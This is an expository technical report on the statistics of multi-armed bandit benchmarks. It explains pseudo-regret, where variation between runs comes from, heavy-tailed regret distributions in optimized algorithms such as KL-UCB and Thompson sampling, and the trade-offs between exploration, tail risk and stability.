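# Reporting run-to-run variability and skewed regret in bandit benchmarks

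## What a bandit benchmark measures

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward that depends partly on chance. It never learns what reward the other arms would have given in that round. A bandit benchmark runs an algorithm on such a problem many times, starting over each time, and measures its regret, the reward it lost by not always choosing the best arm. Regret varies between runs, and for many algorithms a few runs have far higher regret than the rest because the algorithm settled early on a wrong arm. Even so, published comparisons usually lead with an average.

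The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*, date the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson looked for a way to adapt medical trials while the results were still coming in. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements and news stories. The textbook's first example is a machine with two levers. A player has pulled each lever five times and has 20 pulls left. The left lever has paid $10 twice and the right one $10 once, so the averages are $4 and $2, but the left lever is ahead by only one payout. Staying with it exploits what the player knows so far, while going back to the right one explores.

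In the stochastic bandit problem, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the learner does not know. Suppose the left lever pays $10 on 30% of pulls and the right lever pays $10 on 40%. Their mean rewards are $3 and $4, so the right lever is the best arm. An arm's gap is the difference between the best arm's mean and its own, so the left lever's gap is $1. The horizon, T, is the number of rounds, here 30. A run is one play of all T rounds, and N is the number of runs. Each run has its own seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Running the same code with the same seed normally reproduces the same run.

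### Pseudo-regret and realised regret

A player who stays with the left lever for the last 20 rounds will have pulled it 25 times in all, giving up $1 per pull on average. The player's pseudo-regret is $25. In general it is a sum over the arms, as in Fan and Glynn (2024), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*:

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ nᵢ(T)

Here Δᵢ is the gap of arm i and nᵢ(T) is the number of times the run pulled it. The best arm has a gap of zero, so pulling it adds no regret.

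Realised regret is T times the best arm's mean, minus the total reward the run actually produced. In the example, the right lever would earn $120 on average over 30 rounds, and the player has won $30 after the first ten pulls. If the left lever pays on six of the last 20 pulls, the total is $90 and the realised regret is $30. If it pays on nine, the total is $120 and the realised regret is zero, though the player chose the same arms. Ten payouts would make realised regret negative, which is impossible for pseudo-regret.

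Authors use "regret" and "pseudo-regret" differently. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) includes an expectation in its definition of pseudo-regret, so pseudo-regret is a single number for an algorithm on a problem and does not vary between runs. The paper reserves plain "regret" for a comparison between the learner and the arm with the highest total reward on the rewards drawn. Lattimore and Szepesvári define "regret" itself as an expectation. It is safest to check the formula in any benchmark paper. In this report, "regret" alone means the pseudo-regret of one run, and "expected regret" means its true mean over all possible runs.

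The choice matters even when all arms are identical. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has an example in which every arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so every algorithm has a pseudo-regret of exactly zero. Each reward has a variance of 1/4, so the total over 10,000 rounds has a variance of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 50. About a third of runs will therefore show a realised regret above 50 or below −50. With two such arms, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's third quantity averages about 28, because the better of the two arms' random totals is usually above 5,000.

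Reward noise can also exceed expected regret in published test problems. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, simulated two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. After 20,000 rounds, most of their algorithms had pulled the worse arm about 300 times on average, for an expected regret of about 30. The noise in total reward over those rounds has a standard deviation of about 42.

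This noise has little effect on an average over many runs. *X-Armed Bandits*, a 2010 paper, notes that realised regret and pseudo-regret have the same expected value, and averaging over 50,000 runs, as Garivier and Cappé did, cuts the noise from 42 to about 0.2. But extra runs do not reduce the noise's effect on the spread between runs. If one algorithm's pseudo-regret has a standard deviation of 10 and another's has 20, adding reward noise of 42 to both gives realised figures of about 44 and 47, which nearly hides the twofold difference in reliability. This calculation treats the noise as independent of the arm choices, which is only roughly true. Lattimore and Szepesvári favour pseudo-regret for this reason, as the better measure of an algorithm's skill. However, computing it requires the true means, which are known in a simulation but not on a live website.

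The bandit library SMPyBandits, by Lilian Besson, can compute regret from accumulated rewards, an option labelled "less accurate", or from pull counts, labelled "more accurate". The second is the default and takes more memory. In older papers, it can be unclear which method was used. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) plots the "actual regret", the difference between the reward of the optimal machine and that of the machine played, averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 rounds. If this was computed from the rewards drawn and the best arm's mean, then on the paper's problem with success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 157 in a single run and about 16 in the average.

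### The algorithms that recur

The greedy algorithm, or follow-the-leader, pulls the arm with the best estimated mean and never explores on purpose. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) show how it can get stuck on the worst of three arms with means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Every estimate starts at 0.5, so if the worst arm gives a reward on its first two pulls, its estimate rises above the others and the algorithm keeps pulling it.

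Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods score each arm by its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and pull the arm with the highest score. In UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues introduced, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n) for an arm with n pulls by round t. The score of an unpulled arm therefore rises slowly until the algorithm pulls it again.

UCB-Tuned, from the same 2002 paper, shrinks the bonus when an arm's rewards vary little. Its bonus is √((ln t / n) · min(1/4, V)), where V is a cautious estimate of the arm's reward variance and 1/4 is the largest variance a 0-or-1 reward can have. It beat UCB1 in nearly all of the paper's experiments, but Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

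KL-UCB scores each arm by the highest mean that is still plausible given the rewards seen. It measures plausibility with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Garivier and Cappé proved that for 0-or-1 rewards, its expected regret grows as slowly as theory allows at long horizons.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value at random from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one arm has given a reward in 600 of 1,000 pulls, and another has a lower estimated mean but has been pulled only five times. Thompson sampling pulls the second arm about 18% of the time, whereas the greedy algorithm would not pull it.

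Single runs of UCB and Thompson sampling look different even when their average regret is close. *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) plots one run of each on arms with means of 0.85 and 0.8. The UCB curve is bumpy because the algorithm pulls the bad arm several times in a row and then leaves it alone, while the Thompson sampling curve is smooth because its bad pulls are scattered over time.

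### Where the variation comes from

Reward noise can make runs of any algorithm differ, because two runs that make the same first choice can receive different rewards and then make different choices. Some algorithms add their own randomness. Thompson sampling does so in every round, as does a language model that samples its answers. UCB1 is deterministic, so it repeats a run exactly if the simulator gives it the same rewards.

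In contextual bandits, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a user's profile, and the order in which these contexts arrive is another source of variation. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018) builds test problems from ordinary datasets by hiding the rewards of the actions not chosen. Each repetition shuffles the examples and, on the noisy versions, also draws new rewards. All the methods run on the same set of repetitions.

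The problem instance can also change between runs. Some benchmarks fix the arms' means once, while others draw new means for every run, so part of the variation in regret reflects only the difficulty of the draw. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning agents on grid-world maps, splits the variance of a score into four parts: real differences between training seeds, maps that are harder for every agent, maps that suit some seeds better than others, and evaluation noise, which remains when the same trained agent is run again on the same map. When all agents share a fixed set of maps, the variance from map difficulty cancels out of the comparison, but it matters again for claims about new maps. The same holds for a bandit benchmark with ten hand-picked instances.

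Algorithms that contain a neural network also depend on its random initial weights. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares these weights to nature and the stream of data each agent sees to nurture. Fixing one of the two may remove little of the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 paper on language models, reports the standard deviation of the final loss over five training runs per condition. It was 0.0082 when both the weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source alone produced nearly as much spread as both together.

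What a new seed changes therefore depends on how the programmer wired the generators. With one seed for everything, all the draws change together. With separate seeds for the environment and the algorithm, the division is usually this:

| Source of variation | New environment seed | New algorithm seed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward noise | changes | stays the same |
| Algorithm's own randomness | stays the same | changes |
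| Order of contexts | changes | stays the same |
| Problem instance | changes only if the benchmark draws a new one per run | stays the same |
| Initial network weights | stays the same | changes |

A paper that reports "20 seeds" may thus have varied all five sources or only one. Running UCB1 with 20 algorithm seeds on one fixed table of rewards would give the same regret every time, unless ties were broken randomly, so the zero spread would be uninformative. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomising as many sources as possible, and describes leaving the generators unseeded as the simplest way to do so. Using and recording a fresh seed for every run achieves the same and lets others reproduce an unusual result. Besson's library also has an option to draw all rewards in advance, so that every algorithm gets the same ones.

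### Summaries of many runs, and why the mean comes first

The regret of a run is a random variable, and each run produces one draw from its distribution. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) sets up the comparison of reinforcement learning algorithms in the same way. A benchmark summarises N such draws.

If five runs have regrets of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 850, their mean is the sum divided by five, which is 200. Their median is the middle value after sorting, which is 40. The median is also the 0.5 quantile, and other quantiles are defined similarly, so the 0.9 quantile is the level that 90% of runs stay at or below. The standard deviation measures how far runs typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance, about 325 here, and the run at 850 accounts for four fifths of the total squared distance. The standard deviation describes the spread of the runs, unlike a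 confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about an estimate such as the mean.

Of these, bandit theory deals mostly with the mean. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that the expected regret of any reasonable algorithm must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon T, and much later work has been on finding algorithms that reach this limit. The mean is also convenient because expected regret equals the sum over arms of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls, so a proof only has to bound the expected pulls of one arm at a time. Lattimore and Szepesvári say that almost every proof in the field starts from this decomposition. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a reason to leave reward luck out of the target. If regret is measured against the arm that happened to give the most reward, it fluctuates on the order of √T, so no logarithmic bound could hold.

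Bandit benchmarks also measure expected regret. Auer and colleagues proved a bound on UCB1's expected regret and then plotted averages over 100 runs. Garivier and Cappé plotted mean regret on the same graph as the theoretical lower limit, a comparison that only makes sense for a mean, though they also shaded in the quantiles. Simulations are useful because the proven bounds can be very loose. For two arms with mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and 20,000 rounds, the UCB1 bound is about 793, while Garivier and Cappé measured a regret of about 30 for most of their algorithms, including a UCB variant with a smaller bonus.

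Fan and Glynn write that the literature focuses "overwhelmingly" on expected regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári also use it by default, but with a warning. They sketch the distributions of total reward for two learners, A and B, and ask which one a company should choose if the reward is its revenue. B has the higher mean but also a reasonable chance of earning less than A, so a company that cannot afford a bad year may prefer A.

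## Why a few runs have very large regret

Very large regret often begins with a few unlucky rounds. Suppose two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 and otherwise pay 0, and a greedy algorithm pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the higher average. With probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, the better arm pays 0 and the worse arm pays 1 on those first pulls. The better arm's average is then 0, and the worse arm's average can fall but never reach 0, so the algorithm pulls the worse arm in every remaining round. Over 5,000 rounds, it pulls the worse arm 4,999 times, and each pull adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 500.

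The reverse happens with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The worse arm's estimated mean stays at 0 because the algorithm never pulls that arm again, and the regret is 0.1.

The other 74% of runs take longer to settle. In 2% of runs both arms pay 0 at first, and the algorithm then stays for good with whichever arm pays out first. If the program breaks ties at random, this is the worse arm 47% of the time. In the remaining 72% of runs both arms pay 1 at first, and the algorithm stays with one arm until that arm pays 0. If the better arm pays 0 on its second pull, its average drops to 1/2, and in three quarters of such runs the worse arm's average never falls that low. Adding up these cases, more than 11% of runs end on the worse arm.

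A failed run is one in which the algorithm stops choosing the best arm and does not return to it within the horizon. Failed runs have very large regret and make up the upper tail of the regret distribution. They are usually rare, but not very rare for greedy, and a histogram of its regret has two separate peaks, as language models' results on bandit tasks often do. The 8% of runs that go wrong at the first two pulls add 40 to the expected regret at 5,000 rounds and 400 at 50,000, because each failed run adds 0.1 to its regret in every remaining round.

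Algorithms with an exploration bonus can make the same mistake, but they eventually correct it. On the same two arms, for example, KL-UCB scores each arm by its highest plausible mean. At round t, a mean is plausible if its divergence from the arm's average reward is at most ln t / n, where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled. If the best arm has given zero reward in all n pulls, its score is 1 − t^(−1/n). The worse arm has been pulled many times, so its score is only a little above 0.8. The best arm is pulled again when its score passes the worse arm's, at about round 5ⁿ, or somewhat later because the worse arm still has a small bonus.

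| Pulls of the best arm, all paying 0 | Chance | Next pull at about round | Regret by then, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 125 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 625 | 62 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,125 | 312 |

Five bad pulls of the best arm are enough to lose most of a 5,000-round run. Thompson sampling behaves in much the same way. If it starts by treating every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n pulls without a payout, its random draw for the best arm exceeds 0.8 with probability 0.2^(n+1), so it tries the arm about once every 5^(n+1) rounds. Both algorithms collect the least data on the arm that needs more data to correct its estimate.

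### A tail that falls as 1/x

How often a run has very large regret depends on how aggressively the algorithm was designed to minimize expected regret. Fan and Glynn call an algorithm "optimized" if it attains the Lai-Robbins bound, including the constant. Over T rounds, the expected number of pulls of each worse arm is then about ln T / d, where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between that arm's reward distribution and the best arm's. For means of 0.8 and 0.9, d is about 0.044, so an optimized algorithm pulls the worse arm about 192 times in 5,000 rounds, for a regret of 19. KL-UCB and Thompson sampling are both optimized.

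Their main theorem says that for such algorithms, and for reward distributions that meet a technical condition,

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for every x from T^a up to cT, where a is any number between 0 and 1 and c is a suitable constant. Normal rewards with a known variance meet the condition. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the two logarithms tends to 1 as T grows, so constants and logarithmic factors drop out, and a tail of 50/x or of (ln x)/x would also qualify. The power of x is what remains. Ten times the regret is roughly ten times as rare, whereas under a normal distribution it would be practically impossible. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean, falls off at the same rate. Fan and Glynn therefore describe the regret as having a truncated Cauchy tail, truncated because no run can lose more than the horizon allows.

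One half of the proof follows from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds x with probability at most its mean divided by x. If expected regret is 20, at most 1% of runs can have a regret above 2,000. For an algorithm whose expected regret is C ln T, the probability of a regret above cT is at most (C/c)(ln T)/T, which is 1/T on the logarithmic scale. An algorithm with logarithmic expected regret therefore cannot have a heavier tail than this, and the surprising part of the theorem is that optimized algorithms have a tail this heavy.

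The other half is to show that large regret is at least this likely. Fan and Glynn do this with a change of measure, which means computing a probability in one world from what happens in another. Suppose the first world has two normal arms with variance 1, where arm 1 has mean 1 and arm 2 has mean 0. In the second world, arm 2 is the same but arm 1 has a mean m below 0, so arm 1 is the worse arm. There, an optimized algorithm pulls arm 1 only about 2 ln T / m² times and gives nearly every round to arm 2.

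The algorithm can distinguish the two worlds only by their rewards, so the same rewards in the first world would lead it to the same choices. The rewards of arm 2 are equally likely in both worlds, but each reward from arm 1 is less likely in the first world, on average by a factor of e^(−(1−m)²/2). Over 2 ln T / m² pulls of arm 1, these factors multiply to T^(−(1−m)²/m²). In the first world, arm 2 therefore gets nearly all the pulls with at least about this probability.

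The argument works for any m below 0, so the best choice is the m that gives the largest probability. The exponent is −4 for m = −1, −1.56 for m = −4, and −1.23 for m = −9. As m goes to minus infinity, the exponent approaches −1, the limit from Markov's inequality.

With m this extreme, it is unclear how soon the limit applies. A rough calculation assumes a single pull of the best arm. For that one reward to keep the arm from being pulled again for 5,000 rounds, it has to fall about 4.1 standard deviations below the worse arm's mean. This corresponds to a tail exponent of about −1.05 if the gap is 0.1 standard deviations, and about −1.54 if the gap is a full standard deviation. The 1/x law thus sets in earlier for smaller gaps. Fan and Glynn also simulated the tails and found that their approximations held over finite horizons.

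Overrating the worse arm is far less likely to cause large regret than underrating the best arm. To lose a number of rounds proportional to T by overrating the worse arm, a run would need a number of lucky rewards proportional to T, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in T. Underrating the best arm takes only about ln T unlucky rewards, because the algorithm then stops collecting evidence on it. Since e^(−k ln T) = T^(−k), the probability falls only as a power of T. Fan and Glynn proved that, given that a worse arm has had far too many pulls, its average reward is almost certainly close to its true mean. The faulty estimate in a failed run is therefore the best arm's, as it was for greedy.

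A 1/x tail barely affects the mean, but it largely determines any statistic that gives more weight to large values. If a regret of order T occurs with probability of order 1/T, it adds about T × 1/T = 1 to expected regret, but T² × 1/T = T to expected squared regret. Under the same condition as the main theorem, the expected value of (regret)^p grows roughly as T^(p−1) or faster for any p above 1. The standard deviation of regret (p = 2) therefore grows roughly as √T or faster. Between 5,000 and 5 million rounds, ln T grows by a factor of about 1.8, while √T grows by a factor of about 32.

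### When the tail is lighter

The 1/x law holds under a condition on how misleading the best arm's rewards can be. Normal rewards have no lower limit, and an extremely low reward is almost as surprising from an arm with mean 0 as from an arm with mean 1, so it gives the algorithm little reason to distinguish the two. With 0-or-1 rewards, a zero is twice as likely from an arm with mean 0.8 as from one with mean 0.9, so each zero helps tell the two arms apart. Fan and Glynn show that the condition fails whenever the lowest possible reward has positive probability. It holds for continuous rewards with a lower limit, and for unbounded rewards whose lower tail is lighter than exponential.

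For KL-UCB they also found the exact exponent where the condition fails. With two 0-or-1 arms of means μ₁ > μ₂, the probability that the worse arm gets more than x pulls falls as x to the power −c, where

c = ln(1 − μ₁) / ln(1 − μ₂).

For means of 0.9 and 0.8 this is ln 0.1 / ln 0.2 = 1.43. The table of zeros above gives the same number, since each extra zero makes the event 10 times rarer and the wait 5 times longer, and 5^1.43 ≈ 10. Ignoring constants, about 1 run in 20,000 would have more than 1,000 bad pulls, compared with 1 in 1,000 under a 1/x tail.

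The tail is lighter but still a power law. With c = 1.43, the expected square of regret grows roughly as T^0.57, so the standard deviation still grows faster than log T. Smaller gaps between the arms' means bring c closer to 1, and c is 1.18 for arms with means of 0.85 and 0.8. Fan and Glynn proved that every family of rewards they consider contains problems whose tail is arbitrarily close to 1/x.

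Only the two best arms affect the tail exponent. For an algorithm to play the third-best arm for most of a run, both better arms have to look bad at once, so under the conditions of the 1/x law the third-best arm's exponent is −2 or lower. Adding ten clearly bad arms to a benchmark raises the expected regret, because the algorithm has to try them all, but does not change the tail exponent.

Most of this theory assumes that rewards belong to a simple family with one unknown number per arm. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extended KL_inf-UCB, an existing relative of KL-UCB that uses whole observed reward distributions instead of averages, to a broader class of rewards. They proved that it attains the best possible expected regret there and gave the first upper bound on the regret tail of such an algorithm outside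 one-parameter families. If the rewards take finitely many values, their bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly. They also found that the condition for a 1/x tail fails in two of the broadest classes in use, rewards within a fixed range and rewards with a bounded moment. However, a single pair of distributions is enough to break the condition for a whole class, and one of their examples uses an arm whose reward is always exactly 1. With more ordinary arms from the same class, the regret may still have a tail close to 1/x.

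The tail can be heavier than 1/x if the algorithm's assumptions about the rewards are wrong. Suppose KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance 1, but the true variance is 2. According to Fan and Glynn, the tail exponent is minus the ratio of the assumed variance to the true variance, here −1/2, and expected regret then grows at least roughly as √T instead of ln T. Underestimating the variance by 1% is enough to make expected regret eventually grow faster than logarithmically, though the effect would be noticeable only over a very long horizon.

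Rewards that depend on earlier rewards also make very large regret more likely. Fan and Glynn calculated the exponents for 0-or-1 rewards where the best arm has a mean reward of 0.8 and the second-best 0.7. With independent rewards the exponent is −1.34. It rises to −0.58 if the best arm's rewards come in streaks, with a 1 having probability 0.875 after a 1 but only 0.5 after a 0. A benchmark that replays logged data could easily have such streaks.

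### What typical runs look like

An ordinary benchmark would include few of these bad runs. Fan and Glynn (2022) described the more typical runs in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*. They proved a strong law of large numbers and a central limit theorem for both Thompson sampling and UCB. As T grows, the regret of a single run divided by ln T converges to a constant, and the fluctuations in regret approach a normal distribution. With normal rewards of variance 1, regret is centred on the sum of (2/Δᵢ) ln T over the worse arms, and its variance is the sum of (8/Δᵢ²) ln T. For two arms with a gap of 1 and 5,000 rounds, the centre is 17 and the standard deviation is 8.3.

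The central limit theorem is consistent with the earlier result that the standard deviation of regret grows roughly as √T or faster. The theorem describes the shape of the distribution, which is unaffected by any group of runs whose probability shrinks to zero. Failed runs have a probability of only about 1 in T, but their regret is large enough to determine the true variance. A histogram of 100 runs can therefore look like a normal curve while the sample standard deviation is uninformative about the true one.

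The centre of the curve also matches the leading term of expected regret. For an optimized algorithm on a long horizon, nearly all of the mean therefore comes from ordinary runs. With Greedy, by contrast, failed runs contribute at least 40 to the mean at 5,000 rounds and soon make up almost all of it. How much mean regret reveals about failures thus depends on the algorithm, which is awkward for a benchmark that compares the two kinds.

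### More exploration thins the tail

The observation that good expected regret can hide a bad tail is older than these theorems. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvari (2007), in *Tuning bandit algorithms in stochastic environments*, were the first to analyse how tightly regret concentrates around its mean. They studied UCB variants that use the observed variance of the rewards and found, "rather unexpectedly", that the regret concentrates only at a polynomial rate except on very special problems. They concluded that these algorithms look less attractive to anyone who also cares about the risk of regret much worse than logarithmic.

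*Robustness of anytime bandit policies* (Salomon and Audibert, 2011) restates the result that the probability of UCB1's regret exceeding a suitable multiple of ln T falls as about 1/(ln T)³. At 10,000 rounds that is about 1 in 780, before constants. A variant called UCB-H achieves a probability of order 1/T, or 1 in 10,000 at the same horizon, again before constants. It replaces ln t in the bonus with ln T, so it needs to know the horizon in advance. At round 10 of a 10,000-round run, its bonus is twice as large as UCB1's for the same number of pulls. This extra exploration comes early, when mistakes about the best arm are made.

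Audibert and his co-authors had left open whether an "anytime" algorithm, one that does not know the horizon, could do as well. Salomon and Audibert proved that it cannot if all it knows is that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their proof uses a pair of problems that the algorithm can't easily tell apart. For example, one arm has a mean of 0.8 in both problems, while the other has a mean of 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second. If the other arm's early rewards are low, the algorithm could be facing either problem. Sticking with the 0.8 arm is right in the first problem but adds regret with every pull in the second. The algorithm can only find out which problem it faces by continuing to pull the other arm, which adds regret in the first. An algorithm that did well enough in the first problem would therefore get stuck on the 0.8 arm too often in the second.

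The paper also shows that an algorithm that knows the best arm's mean, but not which arm it belongs to, can be reliable at every horizon. If it knew the best mean was 0.9, it could tell that an arm that kept averaging 0.8 was not the best. The paper further shows that even with a known horizon, no algorithm can keep regret logarithmic with a probability significantly higher than 1 − 1/T. UCB-H is therefore about as reliable as a logarithmic algorithm can be.

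These papers mostly gave upper bounds on the tail. Establishing a trade-off also requires lower bounds, which Fan and Glynn supplied. If the exploration term in KL-UCB grows 1 + b times as fast, the tail exponent falls to −(1 + b) or below, and the leading term of expected regret rises by the same factor. They also proved more generally that expected regret grows faster for any algorithm with a thinner tail. The extra exploration also protects against wrong assumptions. With b = 1, an algorithm designed for normal rewards of variance 1 keeps its logarithmic regret up to a variance of 2.

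For the arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8, the calculation with unbroken zeros shows the price and the benefit at three levels of exploration:

| Exploration term | Leading term of regret at 5,000 rounds | Next pull after n zeros, about round | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ ln t | 10 | 25ⁿ | −0.72 |
| ln t | 19 | 5ⁿ | −1.43 |
| 2 ln t | 38 | 2.2ⁿ | −2.86 |

If the best arm returns 0 on its first three pulls, which happens in 1 run in 1,000, the half-strength version will not try it again until about round 15,600. A run of 5,000 rounds ends before then, with a regret of about 500. Nine times out of ten, a set of 100 runs contains no such start, so the estimated mean reflects only ordinary runs, in which less exploration always gives lower regret. A benchmark of 100 such runs would therefore probably rank the half-strength version first.

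At this horizon, the half-strength version may have the lowest expected regret, since unbroken zeros add only 1 or 2 to it. That changes as the horizon grows. At half strength, each additional zero is 10 times rarer but makes the wait 25 times longer, so it adds 2.5 times as much to the mean as the zero before. At full strength the wait is only 5 times longer, so each zero adds half as much as the one before. This is why an exponent of −1 separates logarithmic growth from faster growth. It is also why tuning an exploration constant for the lowest average regret over a few short runs tends to push an algorithm towards faster growth.

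Making the tail shrink exponentially requires accepting much higher expected regret. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, derived the best possible trade-off for algorithms whose expected regret on any fixed problem grows no faster than about T^β. If such an algorithm knows the horizon, the probability of a large regret can fall as fast as e^(−T^β), up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. If it does not, the best possible rate is e^(−x^β), where x is the regret. For example, with β = 1/2, a horizon of 10,000 and a regret of 400, the exponent is about −100 with a known horizon and −20 without. Either would make such a large regret practically impossible, but expected regret is then of order √T, which is 100 here, compared with 9 for ln T. With β = 0, which corresponds to logarithmic regret, the exponential guarantee disappears.

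The algorithm that achieves this is a form of successive elimination, which pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, in *Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, a shorter paper from the same year, trace the algorithm's large regrets to two errors: spending too long on a bad arm before dropping it, and dropping the best arm by mistake. Wide intervals prevent the second error but increase the regret from the first, so they keep the intervals wide early on and then shrink them faster than usual.

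In most benchmarks, the programmer sets the horizon in advance. Papers may not mention whether the program passes it to the algorithm, a small detail that, by these results, can change the tail considerably while leaving the average regret in a similar range.

### Nearly tied arms

Runs can also differ widely when two arms are so close that no algorithm could tell them apart in the time available. With a gap of 0.01 and 0-or-1 rewards, it takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 pulls to see which arm is better, so which one the algorithm chooses in a 10,000-round run is largely luck.

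In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) ran Thompson sampling 20,000 times, for 5,000 rounds each, on two identical arms that give a reward of 1 half of the time. The number of pulls of the first arm was spread over essentially the entire range from 0 to 5,000. Early random differences made one arm look better, so the algorithm pulled it more, and later rewards did not push the split back to even.

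Two arms that tie exactly produce no regret, but with a small positive gap, the spread in pulls carries over to regret. If the gap is 0.01 and the number of bad pulls has a standard deviation of 3,000, regret has a standard deviation of 30. Unlike the distribution that failed runs produce, this one has many middling results and no long tail. Regret cannot exceed 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the worst run has only about twice the average regret of a coin-flipping algorithm.

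*On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) studies which algorithms have this problem, using Lai and Wei's (1982) definition of stability. An algorithm is stable if the number of pulls of each arm, divided by some number that does not depend on the run, approaches 1 as the horizon T grows. Others had already proved that UCB1 is stable. Praharaj and Khamaru proved that a family of algorithms based on MOSS are unstable. These algorithms are minimax-optimal, meaning that their expected regret on the worst problem for each horizon is of order √T, the lowest possible. UCB1 is worse by a factor of √(ln T).

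MOSS achieves minimax-optimal regret by shrinking the bonus of arms it has pulled often and removing it once an arm has had T/K pulls, where K is the number of arms. If two arms are tied, they then lose one of the things that would keep their pull counts balanced. Praharaj and Khamaru asked whether any algorithm could be both stable and minimax-optimal.

Chen and Lu proved that none can. They measure instability by the standard deviation of an arm's number of pulls, taking the largest over the arms. If R is an algorithm's worst expected regret over all problems and S is its worst instability, then for any algorithm that learns at all,

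R × S ≥ C · T^(3/2)

for long enough horizons, where C is a constant. With R of order √T, S has to be of order T, the largest that is possible. For minimax-optimal algorithms this happens on every two-armed normal problem they consider with a gap up to order 1/√T, including an exact tie.

If the gap between two arms is zero, an algorithm pulls each arm T/2 times on average by symmetry, or 5,000 times in a 10,000-round run. After 5,000 pulls, it cannot reliably distinguish gaps that differ by less than about 1/√5,000 = 0.014. To have low regret, however, it must pull the worse arm far less often at a gap of 0.014 than at 0. Since it cannot tell these gaps apart, it sometimes acts as if the gap were 0 and sometimes as if it were 0.014, and its number of pulls varies by about the difference. A more cautious algorithm, whose pulls depend less steeply on the gap, varies less but has higher regret.

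Chen and Lu also used a version of UCB1 with an adjustable bonus to show that the bound is close to the best possible. With one setting of the bonus, R and S are both of order T^(3/4). At 10,000 rounds, the typical size of the swings in pulls then drops from order 10,000 to order 1,000, while worst-case regret rises from order 100 to order 1,000. The trade-off is much better for heavy tails, where increasing expected regret by a constant factor makes the tail visibly thinner.

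However, the adjustable bonus has almost no effect on the spread of regret itself. Chen and Lu found that the worst-case standard deviation of regret stays near √T, up to logarithmic factors, at every setting. Near ties therefore add noise of a known size to regret averaged over runs. They matter more for benchmarks that report how often an algorithm chose the best arm, because that fraction can range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between runs even when regret is small. They also matter when estimating the arms' means from bandit data, since the usual normal-curve confidence intervals rely on stable pull counts. In Praharaj and Khamaru's simulations of the unstable algorithms, the sample means did not follow a normal curve.

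### Heavy-tailed rewards

The phrase "heavy-tailed bandits" usually refers to problems with extreme rewards, rather than extreme regret. In the greedy example, the rewards were only 0 or 1, yet the regret had two peaks that differed by a factor of 5,000. Extreme rewards can also occur without unusual regret if the algorithm estimates the means carefully.

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) showed that finite variance is enough for the same order of expected regret as with normal rewards, provided that the algorithm replaces the ordinary average with a more robust estimate. One such estimate is the median of means, which splits an arm's rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, so that one enormous reward can distort only one block. Even with infinite variance, expected regret can remain logarithmic in T if the mean of |reward|^(1+ε)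 is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, where ε = 1 corresponds to finite variance. However, the constant multiplying log T grows as (1/Δ)^(1/ε) when the gap Δ shrinks. For a gap of 0.1, this factor is 10 if ε = 1 and 100 if ε = 1/2.

The distributions in their lower bound show where the extra regret comes from. For a gap of 0.1 and ε = 1, one arm gives a reward of 5 on 4% of pulls and the other on 2%. For ε = 1/2, the reward is 25, on 0.8% of pulls for one arm and 0.4% for the other. The means are 0.2 and 0.1 in both cases, but when ε = 1/2, most pulls give the algorithm almost no information. Online advertising has this pattern if most visitors buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

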